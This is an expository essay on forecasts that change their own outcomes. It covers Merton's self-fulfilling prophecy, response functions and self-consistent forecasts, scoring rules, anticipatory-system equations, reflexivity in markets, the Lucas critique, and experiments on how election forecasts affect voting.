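# Forecasting systems that respond to their own forecasts

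## How a forecast can change what it forecasts

A forecast is a statement of what will happen or how likely it is. Many forecasts have no effect on the event. Publishing the date of an eclipse, for example, doesn't change when it occurs. Forecasts about people often do affect the outcome, because people hear them and act. A central bank's inflation forecast can influence wage claims, and drivers who learn that a road is clear may fill it. A forecaster who correctly describes such a system before publication may therefore still be wrong about what follows.

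### A bank and a wheat harvest

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) told a parable about a fictitious bank in 1932. The Last National Bank is solvent, and many of its assets are liquid. One Wednesday, a rumour that it is insolvent brings a crowd of depositors to withdraw their money. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, however sound its loans, so depositors who see the queue have a reason to join it. By the end of Thursday the bank has failed. The initially false rumour has become true, and anyone who spread it can cite the failure as proof that they were right all along. Merton contrasted this with predictions about Halley's comet, which do not affect its orbit.

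Merton's main concern was racial discrimination. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions because, they said, Black workers broke strikes. The exclusion left many Black workers with little work other than strikebreaking. As evidence that the exclusion caused the strikebreaking, Merton noted that strikebreaking by Black workers had virtually disappeared in industries whose unions had since admitted them. This is the right kind of comparison, but Merton gave no figures for it.

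Reactions to a forecast can also make it false. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) starts from a case that the philosopher Roger Buck described in 1963. An agricultural economist, who has understood wheat growers' plans correctly, forecasts a glut and a sharp fall in price. Growers read the published forecast, believe it and change their plans, turning so much land over to other uses that the glut never arrives. The price may even rise a little.

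Something like this may happen in real markets. A futures price is a price agreed now for delivery later, so it can serve as a forecast of the later price. In *Futures Markets as Inverse Forecasters for Post-Harvest Wheat Prices*, Firch reported apparently substantial evidence that wheat prices move in the opposite direction from what the futures market indicates, after similar findings for cotton, soybeans and corn. Firch attributes this to people responding to the futures price. The pattern fits Buck's story, but prices alone cannot establish that growers' planting decisions produced it.

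### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

A self-fulfilling forecast comes true, or becomes likelier to come true, because someone made it and people acted on it. A self-defeating forecast comes out false, or becomes less likely to be true, for the same reason. (Other authors write "self-frustrating", "self-negating" or "self-denying"; Merton's own term was "suicidal prophecy".)

The clause about likelihood matters because Merton's definition covers only beliefs that start out false and end up true. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, showed how much that leaves out. Suppose that Smith leads Jones by nine votes among people who have made up their minds, and that ten undecided voters will each toss a coin. Jones wins only if all ten coins come up for Jones, a chance of 1 in 1,024. An analyst then announces on television that Jones will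 win, and 18 people who had not meant to vote turn out for Jones. Now Jones leads by nine, and Smith wins only if all ten coins come up for Smith. The broadcast has raised Jones's chance of winning to 1,023 in 1,024 but has not guaranteed it, so a definition that requires a guaranteed switch from false to true would miss the effect. Kopec instead asks whether publishing a forecast changes the event's probability. This is the only workable test for most forecasts about society, because they leave something to chance.

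Biggs (2009), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, would reserve the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for cases where at least some of the participants do not understand that their own belief helped cause the result. Merton's depositors, for example, think they are fleeing a bad bank, but their withdrawals ruin it. This restriction is useful to a sociologist who studies error, but less useful to a forecaster, whose numbers go wrong in the same way whether or not the public understands why.

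The broader term *reflexivity* refers to a two-way influence between a situation and what people believe about it. Patomäki's *Reflexivity of Anticipations in Economics and Political Economy* summarises the investor George Soros's view that neither fully determines the other. Theorists of anticipation make a related distinction between weak anticipation, in which a system acts on the output of a predictive model, and strong anticipation, in which its expectations help to produce its future.

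People can react to the same forecast in opposite ways. Ludwig von Mises observed in *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science* that people who hear they are sure to succeed may slacken or may redouble their efforts. Both kinds of reaction can also occur at once. In Patomäki's example, a credible forecast of higher inflation leads workers to ask for bigger raises and firms to raise prices, which pushes inflation up, while the government and the central bank take countermeasures, which push it down. The forecaster has to work out the net effect and consider how exact the forecast was. If the upward push is stronger, a forecast that inflation will rise becomes more likely to be right, but a forecast of 5 per cent may not, because the reaction can carry inflation to 7. Exactness also matters in Mises's example of a business boom. Investors who are told in May that the boom will last until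 a crash in December will try to sell before December, so the crash happens, but earlier than forecast.

### From publication to outcome

Buck set conditions for a forecast of this kind, and between them they trace a chain. Someone publishes the forecast; people come to believe it who would not otherwise have held that belief; they act on the belief; and their actions change whether the forecast comes true. (Buck also required that something about the publication or its effects be abnormal or unexpected, which would exclude an agency whose forecasts move the market every month.)

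Each link in this chain can fail. A wheat forecast changes nothing if the economist never publishes it, if growers don't trust the economist, or if they already expect a glut and would have acted the same way without the forecast. Growers may also believe the forecast but be unable to act on it because they have already planted, or the few who do act may farm too few acres to move the price. A forecaster who wants to know whether a target will respond can go through the chain and ask exactly who would have to do what at each step.

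A forecast can also change the outcome without anyone believing it. Harel imagines a scientist who predicts how many newspaper reports about scientific articles will appear in some period. Editors find the prediction amusing or topical and report on it, without any view on whether it is right, and their reports bring the total up to the predicted number. Harel does not count this as a true case of the phenomenon, because nobody reacted to the content of the prediction. Kopec's definition does count it. Kopec's definition is safer for anyone who has to get the number right, because the prediction changed the total even though nobody reacted to its content.

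Keeping a forecast secret from the people it concerns does not stop it from affecting them if a person or program uses it to decide how to treat them. Kopec points out that a school which puts a new pupil in the reading group for poor performers has already expressed a prediction about that pupil. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of recommendation software that predicts a visitor will like a video and therefore displays it prominently. This makes the visitor more likely to watch the video, even though the visitor has never seen the prediction.

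### The response function

One function can describe all these cases. Let p be the forecast probability of some event, and let f(p) be the probability of the event once people have acted on p. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call f the response function. For an eclipse it is flat, because the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. For Merton's bank it rises with p, because forecasting a higher probability of collapse makes collapse more likely, and for Buck's wheat it falls.

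Suppose the chance of a slump in the wheat price, after a forecast of p is published, is f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p. If the forecast is zero, growers plant as they had intended, and the chance of a slump is 80 per cent. If an economist instead publishes a forecast of 80 per cent, growers replant enough to cut the chance to 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.32. The forecast would have been accurate if growers had not responded to it. A forecast of 50 per cent is still accurate after they respond, because 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. A forecast with f(p) = p is called self-consistent, or a fixed point of f.

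A graph shows why a self-consistent forecast, one that equals the probability that results from publishing it, often exists. The horizontal axis is the forecast and the vertical axis is the resulting probability, both from 0 to 1, so the two are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The response function is a curve from the left edge to the right edge. It starts on or above the diagonal, because no probability is below 0, and ends on or below it, because none is above 1. A continuous curve must therefore meet the diagonal at least once, and any point where they meet is a self-consistent forecast, but a curve with a jump can miss the diagonal. The curve can also meet the diagonal more than once. In the bank example, general confidence keeps the bank open and general alarm closes it, so a forecast of safety and a forecast of collapse may each be right if published.

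### From Morgenstern to machine learning

The economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, believed that economic forecasters had no such way out. His 1928 book, *Wirtschaftsprognose*, grew out of a stay at Harvard, where a forecasting service was trying to read the business cycle from a set of statistical curves. Morgenstern criticized this approach on several grounds, though Leonard (2010), in *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and the Creation of Game Theory*, remarks that some of his arguments contradict each other. He held that economic data are too few and too unlike one another for statistical inference, and that the processes behind prices lack the regularity that prediction needs. Those arguments suggest that forecasting is hard, but another suggested that it is impossible in principle, because any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure"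 (quoted in Friedman (2014), *Fortune Tellers*). Morgenstern illustrated this with Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, each trying to guess what the other will do while knowing that the other is guessing too. The chain of guesses and counter-guesses gets worse when more people are involved.

Morgenstern's argument proves less than he wanted. It is sound against a forecaster who ignores how people react to the forecast, but it gives no reason why a forecaster could not allow for the reaction in advance. The detective story also favors his conclusion, because Holmes needs Moriarty's guess to be wrong. Wheat growers want a good price and do not care whether the economist's forecast is right, and Merton's depositors reacted in a way that made the prediction come true.

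Merton published twenty years after Morgenstern, and a formal answer followed in 1954. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, argued that a correct public forecast exists in principle if the response function is continuous. Economists built on that work. Researchers in statistics and machine learning, according to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, worked without it until 2020, when Juan Perdomo and colleagues founded the study of performative prediction, the machine-learning name for prediction that changes its own data. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that forecasters can always efficiently find predictions that match the outcomes they influence, but that such predictions may be undesirable.

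### How forecasters keep score

Evaluators cannot judge a single forecast of a 70 per cent chance of rain by whether it rained, so they look at many forecasts together. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70 per cent chance happen 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, checked 85 rain forecasts in this way. When the forecaster gave rain a chance of 80 per cent or more, it rained half the time, which is the usual sign of overconfidence.

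The same paper introduced what forecasters now call the Brier score. In its modern form it is the average of (p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* uses two forecasts, 0.92 for an event that happens and 0.34 for one that does not. The errors are 0.08 and 0.34, their squares 0.0064 and 0.1156, and the score is the average, 0.061. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. (Brier added up the errors for rain and for no rain, which doubles every figure.)

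A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be unable to tell a wet day from a dry one, as another of Brier's examples shows. It rained on three of ten occasions. A forecaster who gave a 30 per cent chance of rain every time would have been perfectly calibrated, with a score of 0.21 on the modern scale, where lower is better. The actual forecasts, which varied from one occasion to the next, scored 0.095.

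Brier wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to "play the system" by reporting something other than what they thought. His score achieves this for rain. If a forecaster believes the probability of rain is q and reports p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The report does not affect the second term, and the first is smallest when p equals q, so reporting q gives the best (lowest) expected score. Statisticians call any score with this property a proper scoring rule.

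The proof depends on treating q as fixed. Rain does not depend on the report, so q stays the same whichever p the forecaster chooses. Ordinary machine learning makes the same assumption when it fits a model as though the model's predictions could not alter the data. If f(p) replaces q, both parts of the expected score change with the report, so the proof no longer holds.

The scores then become hard to interpret. In the wheat example, an economist who publishes a forecast of 80 per cent every season will see slumps in about 32 per cent of seasons and can expect a Brier score of about 0.45, worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50 per cent every time. Anyone who had announced with certainty that Merton's solvent bank would fail would have scored a perfect 0.

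## Systems that model their future and systems that build it from expectations

A shop that orders umbrellas because its software predicts rain is acting on an expectation, and so are the depositors who queue outside Merton's bank. The shop's order has no effect on the weather, but the queue closes the bank. Researchers who study anticipation have tried to make this contrast precise. One of them, Leydesdorff, argues in *Hyper-incursion and the Globalization of the Knowledge-Based Economy* that social systems use their expectations to construct their own future and therefore "cannot provide predictions". A forecaster who took this literally would give up on markets and elections. The claim is right in one narrow sense, which still leaves forecasters plenty to do.

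### Rosen's anticipatory system

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen gave the standard definition of an anticipatory system in his 1985 book *Anticipatory Systems*. Such a system contains a predictive model of itself, its environment or both, and changes now in line with what the model predicts for later. A reactive system, such as a thermostat, changes in response to what has already happened. An anticipatory system's model runs faster than the events it represents, so the system can act today on a prediction for next week without any influence travelling backwards in time.

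In *Anticipation and Structural Coupling*, Soto-Astorga and Letelier set out four conditions for an anticipating system. It must contain a partial model of another system, and the model's present state must correspond to a future state of that other system. It must act on the other system according to the model's predictions, and by doing so it must preserve something about itself. An organism preserves its organisation, for example, and an umbrella shop that models its customers' demand stays in business.

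Rosen at first let the model influence the system but not the reverse. Dubois (2008), in *New Trends in Computing Anticipatory Systems*, compares this with open-loop control, in which a controller acts on a calculation and never measures the result. A toaster with a timer works like this. The method suits only systems whose behaviour can be calculated almost perfectly, and Rosen called the behaviour of real systems "quasi-anticipatory" because their models fall short of that. He also expected every such model to fail eventually, because it represents only a few variables of a world that is open to new influences. The shop software's forecasts will be wrong when a rival opens next door, even though no customer has ever reacted to them.

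### Weak and strong anticipation

Dubois calls anticipation weak when it comes from a model, as in Rosen's account, and strong when the system itself builds the events it anticipates. One of his examples of strong anticipation is a diary. An entry for a dentist's appointment on Tuesday is hardly a prediction, because writing it down helps get the person to the dentist.

Other authors use "strong" to mean quite different things. *On strong anticipation* (Stepp and Turvey, 2009) applies it to systems that anticipate events without any internal model. A baseball player could in principle catch a fly ball by calculating where it will land, which would be weak anticipation. But a player can also run so that the ball's image keeps rising at a constant speed, and will then reach the landing point without having calculated it. Stepp and Turvey call this strong anticipation because it arises from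 a lawful coupling between player and ball.

Their physical example is a pair of lasers whose brightness varies chaotically. The transmitter receives its own light back after a delay, while the receiver gets the transmitter's light almost at once. The receiver therefore responds to a signal that will affect the transmitter only later, so its brightness follows the same pattern as the transmitter's, but earlier. Physicists call this anticipating synchronization. The receiver contains no model of the transmitter and reacts only to light that has already reached it. In related designs, where the following system compares the leading system's present state with its own past state, the effect disappears if the delay is too long.

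Leydesdorff argues that a person can model the future, which is weak anticipation, but cannot rebuild society alone. Society consists partly of expectations about other people's expectations, which interact and change what happens next. For example, investors, engineers and regulators each have a view of where a technology is going, and its actual direction depends on how those views combine.

These uses of "strong" conflict. Stepp and Turvey call the outfielder strongly anticipatory, although nobody's expectations are involved. The receiving laser is an excellent predictor, since anyone can look at it to see what the transmitter will do next. In this sense of "strong", the claim that "strongly anticipatory systems cannot provide predictions" is false. Leydesdorff (2009), in *The Non-linear Dynamics of Meaning-Processing in Social Systems*, grants that a strongly anticipatory system can predict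 another system if the relation between the two is fixed, but argues that in modern societies this relation keeps changing.

### One equation in three forms

Dubois and Leydesdorff both illustrate their ideas with the logistic equation, a model of growth that slows as room runs out. In *Anticipation in Social Systems*, they derive it for a population in which a share x have social ties and the rest are isolated. The share with ties in the next period depends on how often the two groups meet, so x(t+1) = a x(t)(1 − x(t)), where a measures how sociable the population is.

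With a = 4 and a starting value of x = 0.1, the next values are 0.36, 0.92 and 0.29. Each value follows exactly from the one before, yet the sequence is chaotic, so small errors grow quickly. If the true starting value is 0.1001 instead of 0.1, the twelfth value after the start is 0.61 instead of 1.00. Long-range forecasts of this system fail even though no one's expectations affect it.

Leydesdorff and Dubois then add anticipation. Suppose the people who already have ties respond to how many will be isolated next period, not to how many are isolated now. The equation becomes x(t+1) = a x(t)(1 − x(t+1)), which Dubois calls incursive because the value being computed also appears on the right-hand side. A little algebra removes it from there:

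x(t+1) = a x(t) / (1 + a x(t))

With a = 4 and the same start, the sequence runs 0.10, 0.29, 0.53, 0.68, 0.73 and then settles at 0.75. Near that value, each step removes about three quarters of the remaining distance to it. Adding an expectation has turned a chaotic system into one that is easy to forecast.

The stability of the incursive form does not show that expectations stabilize societies, and it may come only from how the formula treats time. The rearranged formula uses only the present value, and it describes ordinary smooth growth equally well. A population that quadruples each period while it is small, and levels off at 0.75, passes through exactly these values if someone measures it once a period. Krivine, Lesne and Treiner (2004) warn in *From discrete to continuous dynamics and back* that switching between the two kinds of equation can change the behaviour, because a one-variable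 equation that moves in jumps can be chaotic where the corresponding continuous equation cannot.

The third form puts the future value everywhere on the right: x(t) = a x(t+1)(1 − x(t+1)). Dubois calls this hyperincursive. The present now depends on the next state, and solving for that next state with a = 4 gives two answers:

x(t+1) = ½ ± ½√(1 − x(t))

If x is 0.36, the next value can be 0.9 or 0.1, because 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.36 either way round. From 0.9 the system can go to 0.66 or 0.34, and from 0.1 to 0.97 or 0.03. The number of possible states doubles at every step, which makes 1,024 after ten steps. (The equation is the ordinary recursion run backwards. Both 0.1 and 0.9 lead to 0.36 in the original version, so a film of that system played in reverse would have to choose between them.)

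A real system can be in only one state at a time, so something has to select among the possible states. Dubois adds a decision at each step that picks the plus or minus sign. This decision determines the system's path through the states the equation allows, without changing the equation itself. For Leydesdorff, people and organisations make the choices, which can become established rules and routines. He also notes that a social system usually has more than two options.

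If the rule is always to take the higher value, the system moves from 0.36 to 0.90, 0.66, 0.79, 0.73 and 0.76, and approaches 0.75. If the rule is always to take the lower value, it moves from 0.36 to 0.10, 0.03 and 0.01, and approaches zero. Someone who knows the rule can calculate either path to as many decimals as they like, but knowing only the equation and the present state is not enough to tell which path the system will take.

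### What "cannot provide predictions" could mean

In *Strong Anticipation in Social Systems and the Emergence of a Knowledge-Based Society*, Leydesdorff repeats the claim and supports it with the hyperincursive equation. He notes that nobody can compute the system's future states from its historical conditions. This can easily be read much more broadly than the equation supports. It might mean that no unique path follows from the past, that no outside observer's model stays valid, or that no forecast can be right.

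The equation shows that the past does not determine a unique path, since 0.36 can be followed by either 0.9 or 0.1. But it rules out every other value, and most social forecasters cannot narrow the outcomes that far. If a coin toss decides between the two values, an observer can give each a probability of one half and be perfectly calibrated. Past states also help with prediction, because each one shows which branch the system took to reach it. A long run of the higher values is evidence that the next will also be the higher of the two, unless the rule for choosing changes.

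Even this limited result does not hold for every hyperincursive system. Dubois (2014), in *The New Concept of Deterministic Anticipation in Natural and Artificial Systems*, describes a hyperincursive oscillator that is fully deterministic and separates into two incursive oscillators. An equation can therefore refer to the future and still have unambiguous solutions.

The equations don't imply that an outside model must go out of date. The parameter a stays at 4 and the two branches stay where they are, however often the system takes one or the other. To conclude that the model must go out of date, Leydesdorff needs a separate premise, that the relations between parts of society keep changing. This is plausible, but it is an empirical claim, and its importance depends on how fast those relations change. A model that lasts ten years is very useful for one-year forecasts. Rosen's models also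 go out of date, so this problem doesn't distinguish strong anticipation from weak.

The weakest idea is that no forecast can be right. A forecast of 0.9 is correct if the system goes to 0.9, and publishing it may even help if the people choosing are looking for something to agree on. The equations have no term for a published forecast, so they cannot be used to show that publishing a forecast would make it wrong. The response function does have such a term, and as the wheat example showed, some forecasts remain right after everyone has reacted to them.

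Soto-Astorga and Letelier reach a similar result from biology. Rosen tested a model by comparing its prediction with the later state of a world that develops on its own, but Soto-Astorga and Letelier point out that an organism helps to make the world it will meet. They propose testing instead whether the model leads the organism to act in ways that produce a world consistent with the model, which they describe as a fixed-point condition. They leave open when such fixed points exist, whether there is only one, and whether they are stable. But if their account is right, an organism can help to build its future and still predict it correctly.

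The rest of Leydesdorff's claim may be largely a matter of definition. Leydesdorff and Dubois write that in the strong case anticipation is "no longer similar to prediction", much as the diary entry is not a forecast of the dentist's appointment. That seems fair for the diary's owner, but the dentist's receptionist can still predict quite reliably that the patient will turn up.

### Have these equations been tested on societies?

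The evidence for them is mostly mathematical argument and simulation. Leydesdorff and Dubois treat each of 64,000 pixels on a computer screen as an agent. In one run, with a = 3.1, half the screen follows the ordinary equation and keeps alternating between values, while the other half follows the incursive equation and settles into a single colour. They explain the single colour with a limit of 1, but the formula approaches that limit as x becomes infinitely large. Applying it repeatedly with a = 3.1 leads to about 0.68. In later runs, the incursive half takes its input from the other half and produces a simplified picture of it, which they interpret as an observer inside the system. These simulations demonstrate what the equations can do, but they involve no measurements of an actual society.

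*On the dynamics of an incursion describing the interactions* (2010) is a mathematical study of a version of the equations that was proposed for social systems and derives from a model of epidemics. It compares how the model behaves with and without anticipation. The comparison helps establish what the model implies, but not whether any society behaves that way.

The theory would be hard to test on data, partly because of the kind of system it describes. Leydesdorff (2014) holds in *Hyperincursive Cogitata and Incursive Cogitantes* that hyperincursive systems have no physical existence and can only be thought of, so people have to put them into effect. This makes it unclear what a researcher should measure as x. Leydesdorff and Dubois give a commodity's price as an example, with the history of production on one side of the equation and present market conditions on the other. But x is a share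 between 0 and 1, and they do not explain how to convert a price into one.

If the share could be measured, though, the hyperincursive equation would be easy to refute. If a = 4, a share of 0.36 has to jump to 0.9 or drop to 0.1, so a rise to only 0.40 would rule the equation out. The incursive form is harder to test because it produces the same numbers as a plain growth curve, so a good fit would not show that anyone had anticipated anything. Until someone carries out such tests, the equations are best treated as illustrations of how a future can be open, and a forecaster has no reason to fit them to data.

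### Prices that depend on expected prices

Investors and economists have studied the same loop with more conventional tools. In *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987), George Soros applied the idea of reflexivity to financial markets. Because people's understanding is always imperfect, he expected their errors to reinforce themselves for a while and then collapse.

One of his examples was the boom in American conglomerates in the 1960s. Suppose a company has a million shares, earns $1 million a year and trades at $20 a share. It buys another firm with the same earnings for $10 million, and pays with 500,000 new shares. The combined company earns $2 million on 1.5 million shares, so earnings per share rise from $1 to $1.33, although neither business has improved. Investors who mistake this for growth, and still pay 20 times earnings, push the share price to about $26.67. The company then needs fewer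 new shares to make another $10 million purchase. Investors' belief that the company is growing helps to produce the earnings figures that support that belief, until they lose faith or the company runs out of suitable firms to buy.

This describes a mechanism well, and a forecaster could look for its parts: an overpriced share, a company that can spend it and a measure of success that the spending improves. It is much less useful for predicting when the boom will end, because the claim that errors grow until they stop growing is consistent with a boom of two years or ten. Patomäki sees a wider problem in economics, which has no decisive tests between theories, so positions harden easily.

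Economists usually write the loop as an equation for a price. Suppose an asset pays $5 a year and investors require a return of 5 per cent. Today's price is then

p(t) = (5 + expected p(t+1)) / 1.05

If investors expect a price of $100 next year, they will pay $100 now, and the price can stay there indefinitely. If they expect $121 next year, they will pay $120 now. For $121 to be the right price next year, investors must then expect $122.05 for the year after, and so on, with the excess over $100 growing by 5 per cent a year. This path is also self-consistent, because investors' expectations are correct as long as it continues.

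The price equation resembles the hyperincursive one because the present value depends on the next value. But in Dubois's equation a new choice arises at every step, whereas in the price equation the only choice is today's price, which determines the rest of the expected path. Economists often exclude the rising paths by assuming that a price cannot outgrow the economy forever, which is a condition on the distant future. Dubois likewise concludes that starting conditions do not determine a hyperincursive path and that someone has to supply final conditions.

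The price equation still needs an account of what people expect. In 1961 the economist John Muth proposed the hypothesis of rational expectations, which holds that people's expectations are, on average, the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory. It requires that people make no systematic errors that they could have corrected with the information they had. It does not require them to foresee the future, since unexpected news will still move the price. An economist who uses the hypothesis assumes that the expectations in the model are self-consistent and then solves for them.

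That assumption makes prediction possible where Leydesdorff saw an obstacle, but it requires people to know how the economy works, including how everyone else forms expectations, or to behave as though they did. When people are still learning, or when more than one path fits the hypothesis, the hypothesis alone is not enough to predict what will happen. Soros rejected it for much the same reason, since he thought participants' misunderstandings mattered most. The experiments with artificial markets described later give some idea of when each view is closer to the truth.

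### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas used rational expectations to criticize a common way of forecasting the effects of policy. Forecasters estimated relations between economic variables from past data and used them to calculate what would happen under a new policy. Lucas argued that these relations partly reflect what people expected under the old policy. If the policy changes, people's expectations change, and so do the relations.

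Suppose employment rises above its normal level by one point for each point by which inflation exceeds what people expected. For years the central bank has aimed for 2 per cent inflation and people have expected 2 per cent, though actual inflation has varied a little by accident. A statistician finds from the data that employment above normal equals inflation minus 2, and forecasts that a policy of 5 per cent inflation will raise employment by 3 points. The bank announces the policy, people come to expect 5 per cent, and employment does not rise, because the 2 in the equation was the inflation people expected, which has now changed to 5.

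This is the most convincing version of the idea that an outside model cannot stay valid, because it shows what goes wrong, when, and how to repair the model. A forecaster who models employment as inflation minus expected inflation, and assumes that people expect what the bank credibly announces, gets both periods right. Only the version that left out expectations has failed. The repaired model may also break, for instance if people stop believing the bank, but it need not do so immediately.

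The critique is also limited to forecasts made across a change of policy. The statistician's original equation would have continued to work as long as the bank kept its 2 per cent target and people believed in that target. How far a given relation shifts after a policy change is an empirical question. Patomäki, a critic of mainstream economics, finds it striking that the capitalist market economy has kept at least some of its recurrent patterns through all the historical changes in its institutions and regulations. That persistence is hard to reconcile with the view that reflexive systems make every model obsolete.

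### When the distinction matters to a forecaster

The best way to improve predictions of a system that merely uses a predictive model is usually to build a better model of the system, including the predictive model it uses. For predicting the shop's umbrella orders, its software's forecast is more useful than the actual weather, since the shop will order umbrellas for a dry week if the software wrongly forecasts rain.

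When expectations help to determine the outcome, more detail about the past can stop improving a forecast. Better accounts of Merton's bank would confirm that it is solvent, but would not show whether depositors are about to run. To predict that, a forecaster needs to know what the depositors have heard, whom they trust and what they think the others will do. In the hyperincursive example, measuring 0.36 to ten decimal places does not help to choose between 0.9 and 0.1, but talking to whoever makes the decision might settle it. In the inflation example, the useful information is whether people believe the central bank.

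These categories don't show whether a system will react to a particular forecast. A share's price depends almost entirely on expectations, yet it probably won't respond to a forecast by an unknown analyst with few readers. A delivery company's routing software has only weak anticipation, but if it reads a published traffic forecast and diverts a thousand vans, the forecast may be wrong within hours. Soto-Astorga and Letelier argue that purely reactive systems, in which they include today's AI systems, cannot take part in constituting their own environment. But recommendation software raises a video's audience by predicting it, which suggests that a system can change its surroundings without meeting any definition of anticipation.

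For a forecaster who has to publish a number, how the system is classified matters less than its response function. The self-consistent wheat forecast is accurate whether the growers follow a model, a habit or each other. Where the response function is flat, publishing the forecast doesn't change the outcome, so the forecaster can ignore that effect even in a stock market.

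## Finding out whether the target responds, and how strongly

The wheat economist could find a self-consistent forecast because the example supplied the response function. A real forecaster has to estimate that function, and past forecasts and outcomes can be badly misleading. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) report that 83 per cent of the pupils whom a state warning system rated a moderate risk finished high school on time, compared with fewer than 70 per cent of those it rated a high risk. The system gave the high-risk label to pupils who were already more likely to drop out, so treating the gap as the label's effect would wrongly suggest that the label does serious harm. When the researchers compared nearly identical pupils, the label seemed to have either a positive effect or none.

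### What counts as a response

Buck's conditions trace the chain from publication to outcome and depend on what would have happened without publication. Buck calls a published forecast "reflexive" only if keeping it private would have changed whether it came true.

In 1973 another philosopher, George Romanos, shifted attention to how a forecast is worded and spread. On his account, a forecast is reflexive if this "formulation/dissemination style" helps make it true or false. Kopec treated every way of expressing a forecast as a mode of dissemination, with no separate category for wording. Wording still matters when measuring a response, because people may react differently to the same poll when it is presented as a vote share than when it is presented as a chance of winning.

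Kopec's larger change was to ask whether publishing a forecast alters the event's probability. That effect also changes how strongly a successful forecast supports the theory behind it. In one of Kopec's examples, three voters, A, B and C, will each toss a coin to choose between candidates X and Y. An analyst has a theory that A will vote for X, and so predicts that X will win. If nobody hears the prediction, X wins with probability 3/4 when the theory is right and 1/4 when it is wrong, so a win for X favours the theory by three to one. If B hears the prediction and votes for X because of it, the two probabilities become 1 and 1/2, and a win for X favours the theory by only two to one. With other reactions the ratio can rise to four or fall to 3/4. At 3/4, a successful prediction is evidence against the theory.

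When a forecast is of a quantity, testing whether it makes the predicted outcome more probable can miss a large response. Lowe (2018) shows this in *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science* with a theory that predicts people will contribute nothing to a fund that benefits everyone. In experiments that Marwell and Ames published in 1981, most groups contributed between 40 and 60 per cent of their resources, but economics graduate students contributed about 20 per cent. Lowe imagines an experiment in which people who hear the theory give 20 per cent and the rest give 50 per cent. Hearing the theory lowers contributions by 30 percentage points, but the chance that everybody gives exactly nothing is still close to zero. Forecasters of quantities should therefore measure how far the outcome moves.

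Researchers dispute whether economics courses make students more selfish. Some studies suggest that they do, and others that selfish people are more likely to choose economics. Either explanation would produce the same difference between economics students and other students.

### Harel's before-and-after test

Harel objects that nobody can observe what would have happened to a published forecast had it stayed private, and so proposes to compare two periods instead. The test applies to a theory that yields a series of predictions. The theory is self-defeating if it meets four conditions:

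1. Its prediction for an earlier period was true, and its prediction for a later period was false.
2. In the later period, the relevant people believed the prediction.
3. Their belief explains how they reacted.
4. Their reaction was causally sufficient to make the prediction false.

For a self-fulfilling theory, "true" and "false" are swapped. Focusing on belief is an improvement because growers may ignore a public forecast for years before they trust it. The first condition is also a useful check. If the wheat economist's forecasts were already failing before they were published, the growers' reaction is not needed to explain why they fail now.

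Contrary to Harel's claim, this account relies on a counterfactual in its fourth condition, though not in its first. Suppose the economist's private forecasts are right for ten years. In the eleventh year the economist publishes a forecast of low prices, growers believe it and plant less, and a drought then ruins part of the crop. The price rises and the first three conditions hold, but either the growers or the drought may have raised the price. To find out whether the growers' reaction was sufficient, the economist has to estimate what the price would have been with the smaller planting in a normal summer, and nobody observed that price.

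Forecasts stated as probabilities make the before-and-after comparison harder still. If slumps follow 80 per cent of the private forecasts and 32 per cent of the published ones, the economist needs many seasons before and after publication to be sure of the difference, and export rules, seed and rival crops will change over that time too. A comparison group would help, such as growers in a region the forecast did not reach. If only the growers who saw the forecast plant less, then drought and export rules are much less likely to be the cause.

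Harel is right that no one can verify the counterfactual for a single forecast, but researchers can estimate an average effect across many people. If a coin toss decides who sees a forecast, the two groups otherwise differ only by chance, so the behaviour of the people who didn't see it indicates what the others would have done without it.

### Randomising who sees a forecast

Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, ran two experiments of this kind on election forecasts. In the first, 4,151 members of a survey panel read about an imaginary US Senate race in which one candidate shared their views. They saw that candidate's expected share of the vote, chance of winning, or both. An expected 55 per cent of the vote corresponded to an 87 per cent chance of winning. People who saw the 55 per cent figure expected the candidate to get 56.5 per cent of the vote, while people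 who saw the 87 per cent figure expected 64.6 per cent, which would be a landslide. Yet about 93 per cent of people in every group said they would vote. The forecasts changed beliefs, but the survey was a weak test of whether they would change behaviour, because saying you will vote takes no effort.

In the second experiment, voting cost money. The 1,171 players started with $15 and played five rounds. In each round they joined one of two teams, saw a forecast and decided whether to pay $1 to vote for their team. They gained $2 if the team won and lost $2 if it lost. The forecast gave a vote share between 40 and 60 per cent and a chance of winning between 1 and 90 per cent, both of which the researchers had picked at random. A deciding vote would turn a $2 loss into a $2 gain, so a player who cared only about money would pay $1 to vote only if the chance of deciding the result was above one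 in four.

Players were less strict than that, but they voted less when the forecast was more lopsided. A forecast that put the chance of winning 20 percentage points from even reduced voting by 3.4 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data) of 1.8 to 5.1. A forecast 40 points from even reduced it by 6.9 points (3.6 to 10.2).

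Westwood and colleagues detected no effect of the vote share. This is limited evidence that it has none, because the vote shares were never more than 10 points from even. Per point, the estimated effects of vote share and chance of winning were similar, but the estimate for vote share was far less precise. When the researchers allowed for how much each number varied, the chance of winning had a much larger effect. It may be discouraging partly because it takes more extreme values than a vote share does.

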